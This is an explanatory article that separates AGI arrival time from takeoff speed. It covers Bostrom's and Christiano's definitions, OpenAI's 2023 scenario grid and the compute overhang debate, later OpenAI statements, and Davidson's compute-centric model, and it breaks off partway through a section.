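# Arrival time and takeoff speed as separate variables in AI scenarios

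## What arrival time and takeoff speed measure

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence usually estimate the year in which AI will reach some landmark and the time it will then take to become superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The landmark is most often the ability to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do, which is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). People who work on the subject call the arrival date "AI timelines" and the climb from the landmark to superintelligence "takeoff". Short timelines mean that the landmark is near, and fast takeoff means that the climb is brief.

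Estimates of arrival time and takeoff speed matter for different decisions. A legislature that wants rules in force before AGI exists needs to know when AGI will arrive. Its chance to correct those rules after seeing AGI at work depends on how long takeoff lasts. "Fast AI progress" can mean early arrival or fast takeoff, so someone who expects AGI soon and someone who expects a sudden leap from AGI to superintelligence may both use the phrase without noticing that they hold different views.

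### Arrival time

An arrival time is the date on which AI reaches a named milestone, and the date means little unless the milestone is specified. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American policy institute RAND, describes AGI as a family of related concepts and lists eight of them. Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, AGI can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A stricter definition, "top-human-expert-dominating AI", requires a system to match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. The list also includes transformative AI, which is defined by its effects and must change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

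The choice among such definitions can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the RAND team reports, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues read full automation as requiring deployment as well as capability, which would explain part of the gap, but they also count the survey's sensitivity to wording among its weaknesses. In early 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction platform, expected AGI in about 2033, under criteria that set a lower bar than many common definitions. Treating 2033, 2047 and 2116 as forecasts of the same event greatly overstates the disagreement.

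### Takeoff speed

The standard definition of takeoff comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the idea widely known. Bostrom measured takeoff as the clock time a system takes to go from roughly human level to vastly more intelligent than all of present-day humanity combined. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a forum post that compiles the competing usages, he called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days.

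Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likelier than a slow one. His argument, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* lays out step by step, starts from a simple relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. People supply most of the effort at first, and the system itself supplies most of it after a point that Bostrom called the crossover. If effort then grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence doubles at a fixed interval, and the length of takeoff is that interval multiplied by the number of doublings between the two milestones. At six months per doubling, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold rise, would take five years. If recalcitrance falls along the way, each doubling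 is quicker than the last. Bostrom expected effort to rise after human level and recalcitrance probably to decline. This arithmetic assumes a scale on which intelligence can double, and nobody has agreed on one.

This calculation does not depend on the arrival date, since the same five-year climb could begin in 2028 or in 2060. What happens before arrival can still matter. Bostrom listed easy gains open to a new human-level system, including reading the mass of human writing at high speed and running on extra hardware that its owners could buy. One commenter on the reading guide objected that a system that reached human level by gradual improvement would already have exhausted such gains. Today's language models fit the objection, since developers train them on vast amounts of text long before they match people at everything. A sudden climb is easier to imagine where some gains remain unused,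 for instance where there is a compute overhang, meaning existing computing power that nobody has yet used for AI.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different test in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He defines takeoff as slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and as fast otherwise. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year means growth of 100 percent. At about 3 percent a year, close to the recent pace, a doubling takes more than twenty years. In a slow takeoff, people would live through several years of growth without modern precedent before the one-year doubling began.

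Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, checked whether history contains any takeoff faster than "slow" in this sense. Using estimates of world output back to prehistory, he looked for times when output doubled over some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found two apparent cases, one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the start of agriculture. The records for the older case are sparse. Fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be historically rare, but those economies were so unlike today's that the precedents help little in estimating its odds.

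Bostrom's and Christiano's definitions can classify the same events in opposite ways. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish "capabilities takeoff speed", which is how quickly AI improves, from "impact takeoff speed", which is how quickly its effect on the world grows. Bostrom's definition concerns capabilities, and Christiano's concerns impact. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a case in which the two definitions disagree. AI improves steadily for years but remains a small part of the economy until just before it becomes transformative. Output then surges with no four-year doubling beforehand, so Christiano's test classifies the takeoff as fast even though the technology improved gradually. The test also does not classify well an outcome in which output never doubles within a single year.

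### Speed is not continuity

Whether capability rises smoothly or in jumps during a takeoff does not determine how long the takeoff lasts.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level that past progress would have led one to expect. Its size is the number of years of past progress needed for the same gain. If a score has risen two points a year and a new system adds twenty at once, the discontinuity is ten years. This measurement depends on a judgement about which past period to extrapolate from. Technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so a forecaster who extrapolated from the 1700s would have missed the Industrial Revolution. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* raises this as a difficulty for any definition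 of "continuous" that relies on trends.

Growth can be both smooth and very quick. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses the phrase "continuous, but fast" for hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. With this kind of growth, AI can go from human level to superintelligence within months without any break in the curve. Conversely, a single insight might bring AI to human level overnight, after which progress could be very slow for thirty years. That would be a discontinuous arrival and, by Bostrom's bands, a slow takeoff.

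### How "slow takeoff" came to sound like "late arrival"

Christiano's slow takeoff is close to a smooth one, since it rules out a world that looks ordinary until AI suddenly transforms it. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, the forum writer Raemon complains that people will predictably take the phrase to imply longer timelines, and warns that policymakers new to the subject will carry the confusion into their decisions. Raemon attributes part of the confusion to the fact that Christiano happened to expect both a smoother takeoff and a later one, so the label picked up both meanings. Commentators also place the economist Robin Hanson on the "slow" side because he doubted that a single AI project would outrun the rest of the world, even though he argued that AI could make the economy double within months.

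Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of fast takeoff, ran into the same problem in a 2021 exchange. Christiano had written that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky (2021) called this phrasing disingenuous. People who hold slow-takeoff views usually expect the large impact later, counting from the present. It comes sooner only relative to when superintelligence becomes reachable, which each theory of AI progress puts in a different year. Christiano was measuring backwards from superintelligence, while Yudkowsky was measuring forwards from 2021. Once arrival has a date and takeoff has a length, the dispute over "sooner" mostly disappears, leaving a real disagreement about how useful AI will be before it is superintelligent.

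The two variables may still be statistically dependent. Ajeya Cotra writes in *Not all short timelines are created equal* (Planned Obsolescence) that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect a longer wait for the initial milestone. That seems right about people's beliefs, since anyone who thinks AI research is hard will tend to think it hard both before and after AGI. Raemon suspects that a smoother takeoff goes with an earlier arrival, because AI contributes to AI research throughout a smooth takeoff but only near the end of a sharp one. Both arguments are plausible, and they imply opposite relationships, which is a good reason to settle the question with evidence rather than build an answer into the definitions.

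### The four combinations

AGI can come early or late, and the takeoff that follows can be fast or slow, which gives four combinations. The table below shows the year of superintelligence for each, using illustrative values of 2028 for early, 2035 for late, one year for fast and eight years for slow.

| | Fast takeoff (one year) | Slow takeoff (eight years) |
|---|---|---|
| **Early arrival (AGI in 2028)** | 2029 | 2036 |
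| **Late arrival (AGI in 2035)** | 2036 | 2043 |

Superintelligence comes in 2036 if AGI arrives in 2028 and takeoff lasts eight years, or if AGI arrives in 2035 and takeoff lasts one year. A forecast that gives only the year of superintelligence does not distinguish these two futures, and a single scale from slow to fast progress may well put them side by side.

The two scenarios would be very different for anyone trying to respond. With AGI in 2028, governments and researchers have less than two years from late 2026 to prepare, and then eight years to test and regulate human-level systems. With AGI in 2035, they have more than eight years to prepare but only one to react to the systems themselves. Preparation time is useful for building institutions and doing basic research, but less useful for learning how AGI behaves, because until it exists people have only guesses and weaker models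 to work from. Bostrom argues that a slow takeoff is relatively safe because institutions could react to developments as they came, and developers could test more powerful systems one increment at a time. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* puts his point in terms of having enough time to coordinate and to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Calendar time only roughly measures the opportunity to prepare. Some critics of Bostrom argue that the work required to align a system would be a better measure, though a harder one to apply. A government that ignores AGI for seven of the eight years gains little from them, while a laboratory with thousands of capable AI researchers working on safety might gain a great deal from a single year.

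The labels "fast" and "slow" are also relative. One year and eight years both fall inside Bostrom's moderate band. Cotra says that in current usage, a fast takeoff produces vastly superhuman AI within months and a slow one transforms the world within a matter of years, so most of what people now call slow would have been called moderate in 2014. Giving durations avoids this problem. The dates alone are not enough to classify the two 2036 futures under Christiano's test, because the result depends on how much AI had already raised economic growth before AGI arrived.

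### Moving the milestone moves time between the variables

Arrival time is the date of the starting milestone, and takeoff is measured from that date, so changing the milestone's definition changes both. For a fixed superintelligence date, a lower bar for AGI makes arrival earlier and takeoff longer by the same number of years.

Forecasters who agree on every event can still report different arrival times and takeoff speeds if they define AGI differently. Suppose that in 2028 a system can do most economically valuable work as well as people, which meets the definition in OpenAI's charter, but still lags the best specialists in many fields. Only in 2035 does a system match top experts at virtually every cognitive task, and superintelligence follows in 2036. A forecaster who uses the charter's definition reports AGI in 2028 and an eight-year takeoff, which falls in the early, slow corner of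 the table. A forecaster who requires expert-level performance reports AGI in 2035 and a one-year takeoff, which falls in the late, fast corner.

Cotra, who prefers to measure takeoff by the pace of physical technology, argues that forecasters with the shortest timelines, a year or two, are disproportionately likely to have a milder version of AGI in mind. In her view, this exaggerates how long they expect takeoff to last. Some of the apparent belief in slow takeoff may therefore come from a low bar for arrival.

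Moving the upper milestone changes takeoff length without changing arrival time. Bostrom set his endpoint above the combined intellect of humanity, a much higher bar than outperforming the best individual humans. In the earlier illustration, with a doubling every six months, a thousandfold rise took five years. Defining superintelligence as only a thirty-two-fold rise would cut that to two and a half years at the same rate of progress. A forecast of takeoff length is therefore incomplete unless it defines both milestones.

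The spread of AI through the economy is separate from both arrival and takeoff, because a laboratory may have a capable system long before most firms reorganise their work around it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the existence of a capability from its deployment and from the transformation of society. They note that productivity gains from electricity in American factories came two to four decades after adoption, but caution that software can spread much faster.

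## OpenAI's grid of 2023: early or late arrival, slow or fast takeoff

In "Planning for AGI and beyond", a 2023 essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a two-by-two matrix of scenarios for AGI, by which he meant AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. He wrote that AGI could arrive soon or far in the future, and that the takeoff from the first AGI to its more powerful successors could be slow or fast. He said that many people at OpenAI considered early arrival with slow takeoff the safest quadrant.

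Sam Altman thought early arrival would make coordination easier and probably bring a slower takeoff, because there would be less of a compute overhang. He expected a slower takeoff to give people more time to adapt to AI and to work out by experiment how to make it safe. He gave no dates, durations or probabilities for any of the four combinations.

Elsewhere in the essay, OpenAI prefers a gradual transition to a sudden one, because gradual change gives institutions time to understand the technology and regulate it. Altman also expected that even a transition that started slowly would happen "pretty quickly in the final stages". A takeoff that moves slowly for years and then finishes in weeks does not fit neatly into either column of the grid, because it is slow overall but gives people little time with the most dangerous systems.

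### The case for early arrival and slow takeoff

The most detailed version of the argument is *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a 2023 forum post that reconstructs how someone might arrive at Altman's view. Its two authors did not work at OpenAI or have contact with its leaders, and neither fully accepted the argument. They discuss a takeoff that is continuous as well as slow because they think this makes the case strongest and is probably what Altman had in mind.

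Like Bostrom, the authors consider a slow takeoff safer because it gives institutions time to react and coordinate. A continuous takeoff avoids sudden jumps in capability that existing safety methods and laws couldn't handle. Continuity also helps if researchers use each generation of AI to make the next one safe, for instance by using GPT-5 to align GPT-6, because each model is never much less capable than the one it helps align. The authors say that a slow takeoff also gives more companies and countries time to acquire powerful models. They think early arrival would reduce this problem, since a few Western companies would probably still be in the lead.

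The argument also depends on early arrival making a slow takeoff more likely. In 2023 a handful of companies led the field, and most of them openly supported safety work. A slowdown requires the leaders to agree, which is easier while they are few and harder once Chinese companies or less cautious newcomers catch up. Training also took so much computing power that outsiders could see who was doing it, and that might not last. Later companies could be just as cautious, however, if understanding of AI risk grows a great deal.

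They also have to show that time during takeoff is more useful than time before it, because early arrival leaves less time before takeoff. Safety researchers could experiment on very powerful systems during a slow takeoff, and might do most of their useful work then. Lawmakers tend to respond to events, so the most useful time for regulation is when very powerful systems are in use but AGI is not yet. The public would also learn from living with AI how to use it well and resist its misuse.

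OpenAI concedes that late arrival with an equally slow takeoff would be safer still, since it allows the same time during takeoff and more time beforehand. Its case for early arrival therefore rests entirely on the claim that early arrival makes a slow takeoff more likely. If a government could guarantee an eight-year takeoff whenever AGI came, this argument would give it no reason to want AGI sooner.

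Even the safest of the four combinations might be very dangerous. The authors suggest that companies could slow down once tests revealed dangerous abilities, and that AI assistants could do much of the alignment research. That would require the research to be much easier to check than to produce. The authors say they understand this part of the argument least, and one reader objected that people could not reliably check the work of systems smarter than themselves.

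### How a compute overhang forms

A hypothetical example shows how an overhang could speed up takeoff. Suppose that training the first AGI takes a fixed amount of computation, that the price of computation halves every two years, and that the training run costs $32 billion today, the most any company can raise. A company that trains AGI today must then wait for more money, new chip factories and new power supplies before it can train a successor with ten times as much computation, and that wait slows takeoff.

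If everyone stopped working on AI for ten years while chip makers carried on, the price of computation would halve five times, and the same training run would cost $1 billion. The first company to train AGI could then spend thirty-two times as much on its next model almost at once, and could run many more copies of the first one.

The forum post lists several ways in which such a gap could open. Chip technology could improve suddenly, investors could suddenly supply far more money, or a moratorium could halt large training runs while hardware kept improving. The post concludes that a leading company might do better to use computing power as it becomes available, even if AGI then comes sooner.

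The invented example compares steady work with a ten-year halt, whereas OpenAI's grid compares early with late arrival. One reader of Altman's essay pointed out that AGI could take ten years because people worked on it for ten years, or because they stopped for ten years and then built it quickly. Only the halt builds up an overhang of this kind. If AGI comes late because it is hard, companies may be spending all they can on computing throughout, leaving no large reserve.

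Early arrival may even leave more computing power unused. Readers in 2023 observed that companies could still increase their spending a lot, so AGI within a few years would arrive before anyone had reached the limit. If AGI costs $1 billion to train when companies can raise $32 billion, the gap is thirty-two-fold, the same as after the ten-year halt in the example.

Part of this dispute comes from the word "overhang". Some people mean computing power that companies could buy or use but have not. Others mean the room for better algorithms once AGI exists. An AI that redesigned itself to need less computation could do more on the same machines. Early arrival does not necessarily imply a smaller overhang in this second sense, though one reader thought it plainly did. A company that reaches AGI early by spending heavily on crude algorithms leaves more improvements for the AI to find.

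### Early arrival is different from hurried arrival

Early arrival and slow takeoff could be correlated without either causing the other, though Daniel Kokotajlo has doubted that they are correlated at all. If AGI needs little computation, it will probably come early, but a company that spends more to try to bring it about sooner does not change how much computation it needs.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* works through this difference. Its author treats capability as a sum of three terms:

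capability = log(spending) + log(computation per dollar) + log(capability per unit of computation)

The third term measures software efficiency. Takeoff begins when the sum reaches a fixed level, such as the level at which AI can automate more than 90 percent of cognitive work. Each term also has a limited stock of improvements still to come, which the author calls its overhang. Because the total at the start of takeoff is fixed, a larger contribution from spending means a smaller one from hardware and software. Heavy spending therefore uses up the spending overhang but starts takeoff while more software improvements remain undiscovered.

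Software improvements matter most for speed, since AI researchers can make them without waiting for new factories. Heavy spending also increases the number of those researchers, because a bigger training run needs a bigger supercomputer, which can run many copies of the trained AI as soon as training ends. In the takeoff model, a hundredfold rise in spending allows ten times as many copies, but research output rises only about threefold because the copies partly duplicate one another's work.

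The author compared a baseline with a case in which companies use up the spending overhang three times as fast before takeoff. Without the effect of extra copies, the maximum takeoff speed rose from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute a year. With that effect, it rose from 24 to 52. These speeds are extremely high, and the author presents them only as illustrations.

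In this model, an earlier arrival can still come with a slower takeoff. A forecaster who learns that AGI needs a smaller training run than expected should expect both, because the run can happen sooner and the smaller supercomputer used for it can run fewer copies of the AGI. But a company that brings AGI forward by spending more should expect a faster takeoff.

The effect of spending depends on how far off AGI is. If spending would reach its ceiling before takeoff anyway, spending more now doesn't change the speed of takeoff and gives researchers more time to study highly capable models. The model also gives some support to the overhang argument. A pause that mainly stops work on software leaves more software improvements for AI to make later, so takeoff is faster.

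The results depend heavily on assumptions that the author set somewhat arbitrarily, including a baseline that puts the start of takeoff near 2040. The model measures the maximum speed of takeoff, not its length, and it leaves out the safety research lost when AGI comes sooner. One commenter objected that the spending overhang is not fixed, because the world's spending on AI chips doubles every couple of years. Raising spending quickly gives the overhang less time to grow, which is a point in OpenAI's favour. But in a similar test on Tom Davidson's more detailed model, faster growth in spending also produced a faster takeoff.

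### What a month is worth

If OpenAI is right that hurrying lengthens takeoff, hurrying is worthwhile only if the months added to takeoff are sufficiently more valuable than the months lost before it. One commenter on the 2023 reconstruction estimated how many months are lost for each month gained by assuming that hardware and algorithms contribute equally to AI progress.

If AI development paused for six months while chip makers kept working, companies would have three months of progress to use as soon as the pause ended, because hardware supplies half of normal progress. The pause would therefore trade three months at a higher level of AI for six more months at the present level, and later milestones would arrive three months later.

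If a month during takeoff is worth *w* times as much as a month before it, refusing the pause is better only if 3*w* exceeds 6, or *w* exceeds 2. At *w* = 1.5, the three takeoff months are worth 4.5 early months, less than the six given up. At *w* = 10, a figure another commenter proposed for alignment research, they are worth 30.

This calculation assumes that the three lost months fall during takeoff. If the pause came several years before AGI, companies could use up the stored computing power soon afterward and return to their usual pace long before takeoff. They would then lose three ordinary months and no takeoff time. The exchange matters most when the pause comes just before takeoff.

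Someone can think safety work is much more valuable late than early and still oppose speeding up AI. One participant in the discussion of Altman's essay thought most current safety work was worth less than a tenth as much as work done close to a catastrophe. The same person thought faster AI progress had probably been harmful on balance since about the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They thought building GPT-3 in 2010 would have been better, because researchers would have found the easy gains earlier and later progress would have been slower. By 2023 that opportunity had largely passed.

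If higher spending shortens takeoff, as the backfire model implies, the trade is a loss at every value of *w*, because the company loses months both before and during takeoff. Whether higher spending shortens or lengthens takeoff is therefore a more basic question than the relative value of those months.

### Disagreement about the safest combination

Some readers of Altman's essay ranked the grid differently. One tentatively preferred late arrival with fast takeoff, the opposite of OpenAI's preference. This reader agreed that a slow takeoff lets researchers solve technical problems by trial and error, but thought it also prolongs the economic pressure on companies to release unsafe models. Late arrival, on this view, gives researchers more time to solve the technical problems in advance.

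Another reader replied that a slow takeoff would probably include warning shots, meaning smaller accidents that persuade companies and governments to act and so reduce the pressure to rush. The first reader accepted that this could happen but doubted it would outweigh the longer competition. They also discussed the point about China, which is strong if the alternative to early arrival is AGI in thirty years but much weaker if the alternative is ten. Neither had evidence to settle the matter, which depends on how companies and governments would behave in a situation that has never arisen.

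Another objection is that companies cannot choose a slow takeoff. If the technology allows AI to improve itself within weeks, OpenAI's preference for a slow takeoff has little effect, but its spending and product releases can still bring arrival forward. One commenter answered with an expected-value calculation based on two equally likely worlds. In the first, takeoff is fast whatever companies do and alignment is hard, so humanity's chance of survival is 0 percent if they accelerate and 1 percent if they do not. In the second, overhangs largely determine takeoff speed, and acceleration raises the chance of survival from 5 percent to 50 percent. Averaged over both worlds, the chance of survival is 25 percent with acceleration and 3 percent without it.

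The commenter invented these numbers, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on the jump from 5 to 50 percent. That jump assumes that acceleration uses up the overhang without creating a larger one in software, which conflicts with the backfire model.

Others doubted the argument because it suited OpenAI. Critics noted that the release of ChatGPT had intensified competition, which made the coordination Altman described harder, and they asked why someone worried about a compute overhang would raise money to manufacture more AI chips. The blog post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares OpenAI's essay to a statement in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. A convenient argument can still be correct, but OpenAI's commercial interest in moving quickly is a good reason to check the overhang claim especially carefully.

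### What OpenAI has written since

OpenAI's later statements deal mostly with how AI will advance and how to control that advance. In early 2025 Altman told Reddit users that he found a fast takeoff more plausible than he had a couple of years earlier, according to Maginative's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI's Reddit AMA*.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published by early March 2025, says that the company used to see AGI as a discontinuous moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. This position was not entirely new, since Altman's 2023 essay had already called the first AGI "a point along the continuum of intelligence".

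OpenAI concluded from continuity that the way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and learn from it. It cited its caution over GPT-2, a 2019 model that it initially withheld, as a product of the older view. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the statement but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argued that OpenAI had already followed the gradual approach by releasing GPT-2 in stages.

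The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-standing critic of the race to superintelligence, published a sharper reply, *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* (2025). It is part of a series that presents individual views, not the institute's. The reply argues that OpenAI seemed to use "continuous" to mean slow and manageable, although OpenAI also predicted a world more different from today's than today's is from the 1500s. Centuries of change in a few years would not be gradual, however predictable the curve. OpenAI had said only that the transformation would start within a few years, so the reply somewhat overstates OpenAI's prediction. The objection still holds, because a smooth curve can rise too quickly for anyone to learn much between one release and the next.

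TechRadar reported that in June 2025 Altman described AI progress as a gentle curve, though one already "past the event horizon". That November, OpenAI asked whether the whole field should slow down as AI approached recursive self-improvement, when AI systems can improve themselves.

OpenAI's measurements from 2026 make a slow takeoff harder to defend. They use log-perplexity, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting text or code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the scores that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. The test data came from OpenAI's own code, so the figures describe one company's models on one kind of material. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026),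 in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls the score a good candidate for one measure of progress among others.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) proposed the score as a common yardstick for AI developers. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports his account of which abilities appeared as the score fell. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold fluent conversations, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully step by step. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw powerful new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Nobody could predict which abilities would appear at these scores, and Pachocki expects more between 0.68 and 0.7 without knowing what they will be.

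A smooth fall in the score can therefore produce abrupt changes in what AI can do, which weakens OpenAI's 2025 argument that the current system is a good guide to the next. Pachocki also warned that AI-driven research could lead to a sudden rush of advances in training "as soon as 2027". He attributed the acceleration of 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation.

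By late 2026 OpenAI was proposing to slow progress deliberately. In September Altman wrote that "pacing" meant accepting slower progress than might be possible, but not stopping (The Free Press Journal, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). On 30 November he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). Under their proposal, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI favours using perplexity, alongside other tests, to set the thresholds. Altman and Brockman added that the company would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

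In 2023 Altman hoped that early arrival would bring a slow takeoff because less computing power would be in reserve. The 2026 proposals would slow takeoff by agreement, whatever the arrival date, and other writers have since developed this approach into detailed plans. But the proposals could also create the overhang that worried Altman. If companies hold their models at a threshold while chip makers keep improving hardware, unused computing power builds up, and the first model trained after the limit rises could be a large jump. A threshold based on perplexity offers some protection because it limits how well a model predicts, not how much computing power is used to train it. A company with a lot of spare computing power would still be bound by the next threshold, provided that it measured perplexity often enough during training to know when to stop.

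## Davidson's compute model: one calculation that gives both answers

OpenAI's grid linked early arrival to slow takeoff but gave no numbers for either. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, supplied numbers in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About AI Takeoff Speeds* (2023). His model calculates both an arrival date and a takeoff length from the same assumptions about computing power, research and investment.

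### Cotra's forecast of a date

Davidson started from the biological anchors report, which Ajeya Cotra wrote for the same foundation in 2020. Cotra used the human brain and evolution as guides to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. She then projected that better algorithms would lower this requirement each year, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets would raise the amount of computation a developer could afford. In her model, transformative AI arrives when a developer can afford the required computation, and her median date for that was 2050.

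Cotra assumed that algorithms and chips would each double in efficiency about every two and a half years. Together, these gains would add roughly a quarter of an order of magnitude to effective compute each year, and the rest of the growth would have to come from higher spending.

This method gives an arrival date but not a takeoff speed, because it has only one threshold and so no second milestone to measure a duration from. It also assumes that the trends continue at the same rates regardless of what AI can do, so a system just short of the threshold does not speed up the research needed to cross it.

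### What Davidson added

Davidson introduced an earlier milestone, AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find automating the tasks profitable and could do it within a year. He estimates that such AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, because workers receive about half of the roughly $100 trillion now produced and AI could do a fifth of their work.

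In his model, takeoff is the time from that point until AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks. He defines AGI as AI that can do those tasks as well as a human professional. Full automation also requires enough chips to run all the copies, but chips are rarely the obstacle in his simulations, so AGI and full automation arrive at nearly the same time.

Davidson's takeoff therefore ends about where Bostrom's begins. It covers the last years before AGI, so adding its length to the arrival date would count those years twice. Davidson chose this period because he thought people disagreed more about the rise from hugely useful but sub-human AI to human level.

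Davidson places both milestones on a scale of effective compute in the largest training run. Effective compute is the product of software efficiency, computation per dollar and dollars spent, the same three quantities as in the backfire model of the previous section, so their growth rates add. His median estimate of the requirement for AGI is 10³⁶ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) with 2020 algorithms. His best guess for AI that can do 20 percent of tasks is 10³² FLOP. He calls the distance between the two requirements, here four orders of magnitude, the effective FLOP gap.

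The evidence for four orders of magnitude is thin, and Davidson's Open Philanthropy report treats anything from one to eight as plausible. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cover the gap, which implies about five orders. A comparison with human brains gives a smaller figure. People with brains 10 percent larger score about five IQ points higher on average. Extrapolating to a brain ten times larger gives a gain of about 120 points, so one or two orders seem enough to cross the gap. Davidson calls this extrapolation heroic. It also ignores the possibility that AI will be far better than people at some tasks while remaining far worse at others, which would let it automate a fifth of work long before it could do everything.

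### A simplified version

Suppose that effective compute grows by a constant *g* orders of magnitude a year. AGI needs *R* orders more than the largest training run so far, and the last *G* of those orders lie between 20 percent automation and AGI. Then:

years until AGI = *R* ÷ *g*

years of takeoff = *G* ÷ *g*

If *R* is 8, *G* is 4 and *g* is 1, AGI arrives in eight years, and takeoff happens during the last four. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

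| | *R* | *G* | *g* | Years until AGI | Years of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Faster growth | 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Lower requirement | 6 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Narrower gap | 8 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 2 |

Faster compute growth shortens both the wait for AGI and the takeoff. A lower compute requirement for AGI changes only the arrival date, and a narrower gap changes only the takeoff. These last two results hold only if the gap is no larger than the remaining distance to AGI. If AGI were three orders of magnitude away, a gap of four would mean that AI could already automate more than 20 percent of cognitive tasks, which was plainly untrue when Davidson wrote.

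Growth in his model varies over time. He assumes that investors and governments "wake up" to the value of AI once it can readily automate about 6 percent of tasks, and that spending then climbs much faster. The share of the world's AI chips in the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a ceiling. Effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the share is rising and about 0.4 a year afterwards. If the rising share accounts for one of the four orders of magnitude, the other three take 3 ÷ 0.4, or about eight years.

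Modeling human investment more fully, with more of the obstacles to spending money usefully, lengthens this to about twelve years. Allowing AI to help with the work then shortens it to about five.

### How partial automation brings AGI forward

That help starts well before AGI. When AI takes over a share *x* of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest. If AI at least keeps pace on its own tasks, total output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *x*). Running more copies raises output further, up to a limit set by the tasks that only people can do. With Davidson's estimate of how severe that bottleneck is, the limit is 1 ÷ (1 − *x*)³. Automating 20 percent of research therefore multiplies output by between 1.25 and about 2, and automating half multiplies it by between 2 and 8. He also assumes that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the economy as a whole, so AI may already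 be doing, say, 40 percent of research tasks when it can do 20 percent of all work.

In Davidson's simulations, automation shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. A simple calculation gives the same figure. Let *f* be the share of the distance still to cover, and suppose that progress runs at 1/*f* times its ordinary speed. Covering the remaining distance then takes *f*²/2 units of time instead of *f*. If takeoff begins with *f* at 0.8, the time falls from 0.8 to 0.32, a factor of 2.5.

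With this feedback, the separation in the table no longer holds. Suppose growth stays at one order of magnitude a year until AI can automate 20 percent of tasks, then runs at 2.5 orders a year. With AGI still eight orders away, the results depend on the gap as follows.

| Gap (orders) | Years before takeoff | Years of takeoff | Years until AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
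| 6 | 2 | 2.4 | 4.4 |

A wider gap now means a longer takeoff and an earlier AGI. AI becomes useful to researchers sooner, so more of the progress toward AGI happens at the higher speed. Widening the gap from two orders of magnitude to six lengthens takeoff by 1.6 years and brings AGI forward by 2.4 years. Davidson reports almost the same tradeoff from his full simulation, where a takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by about three years if the difficulty of AGI is held fixed.

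Partial automation also explains most of the difference between his dates and Cotra's. With the same distribution of training requirements, her method gives a median of 2053 for AGI and his gives 2043. He attributes about six of those ten years to help from pre-AGI systems and about two to faster growth in spending on training.

### Why an easier AGI means a faster takeoff

In the simplified table, lowering the requirement for AGI left takeoff unchanged. In Davidson's model it makes takeoff shorter, for two reasons.

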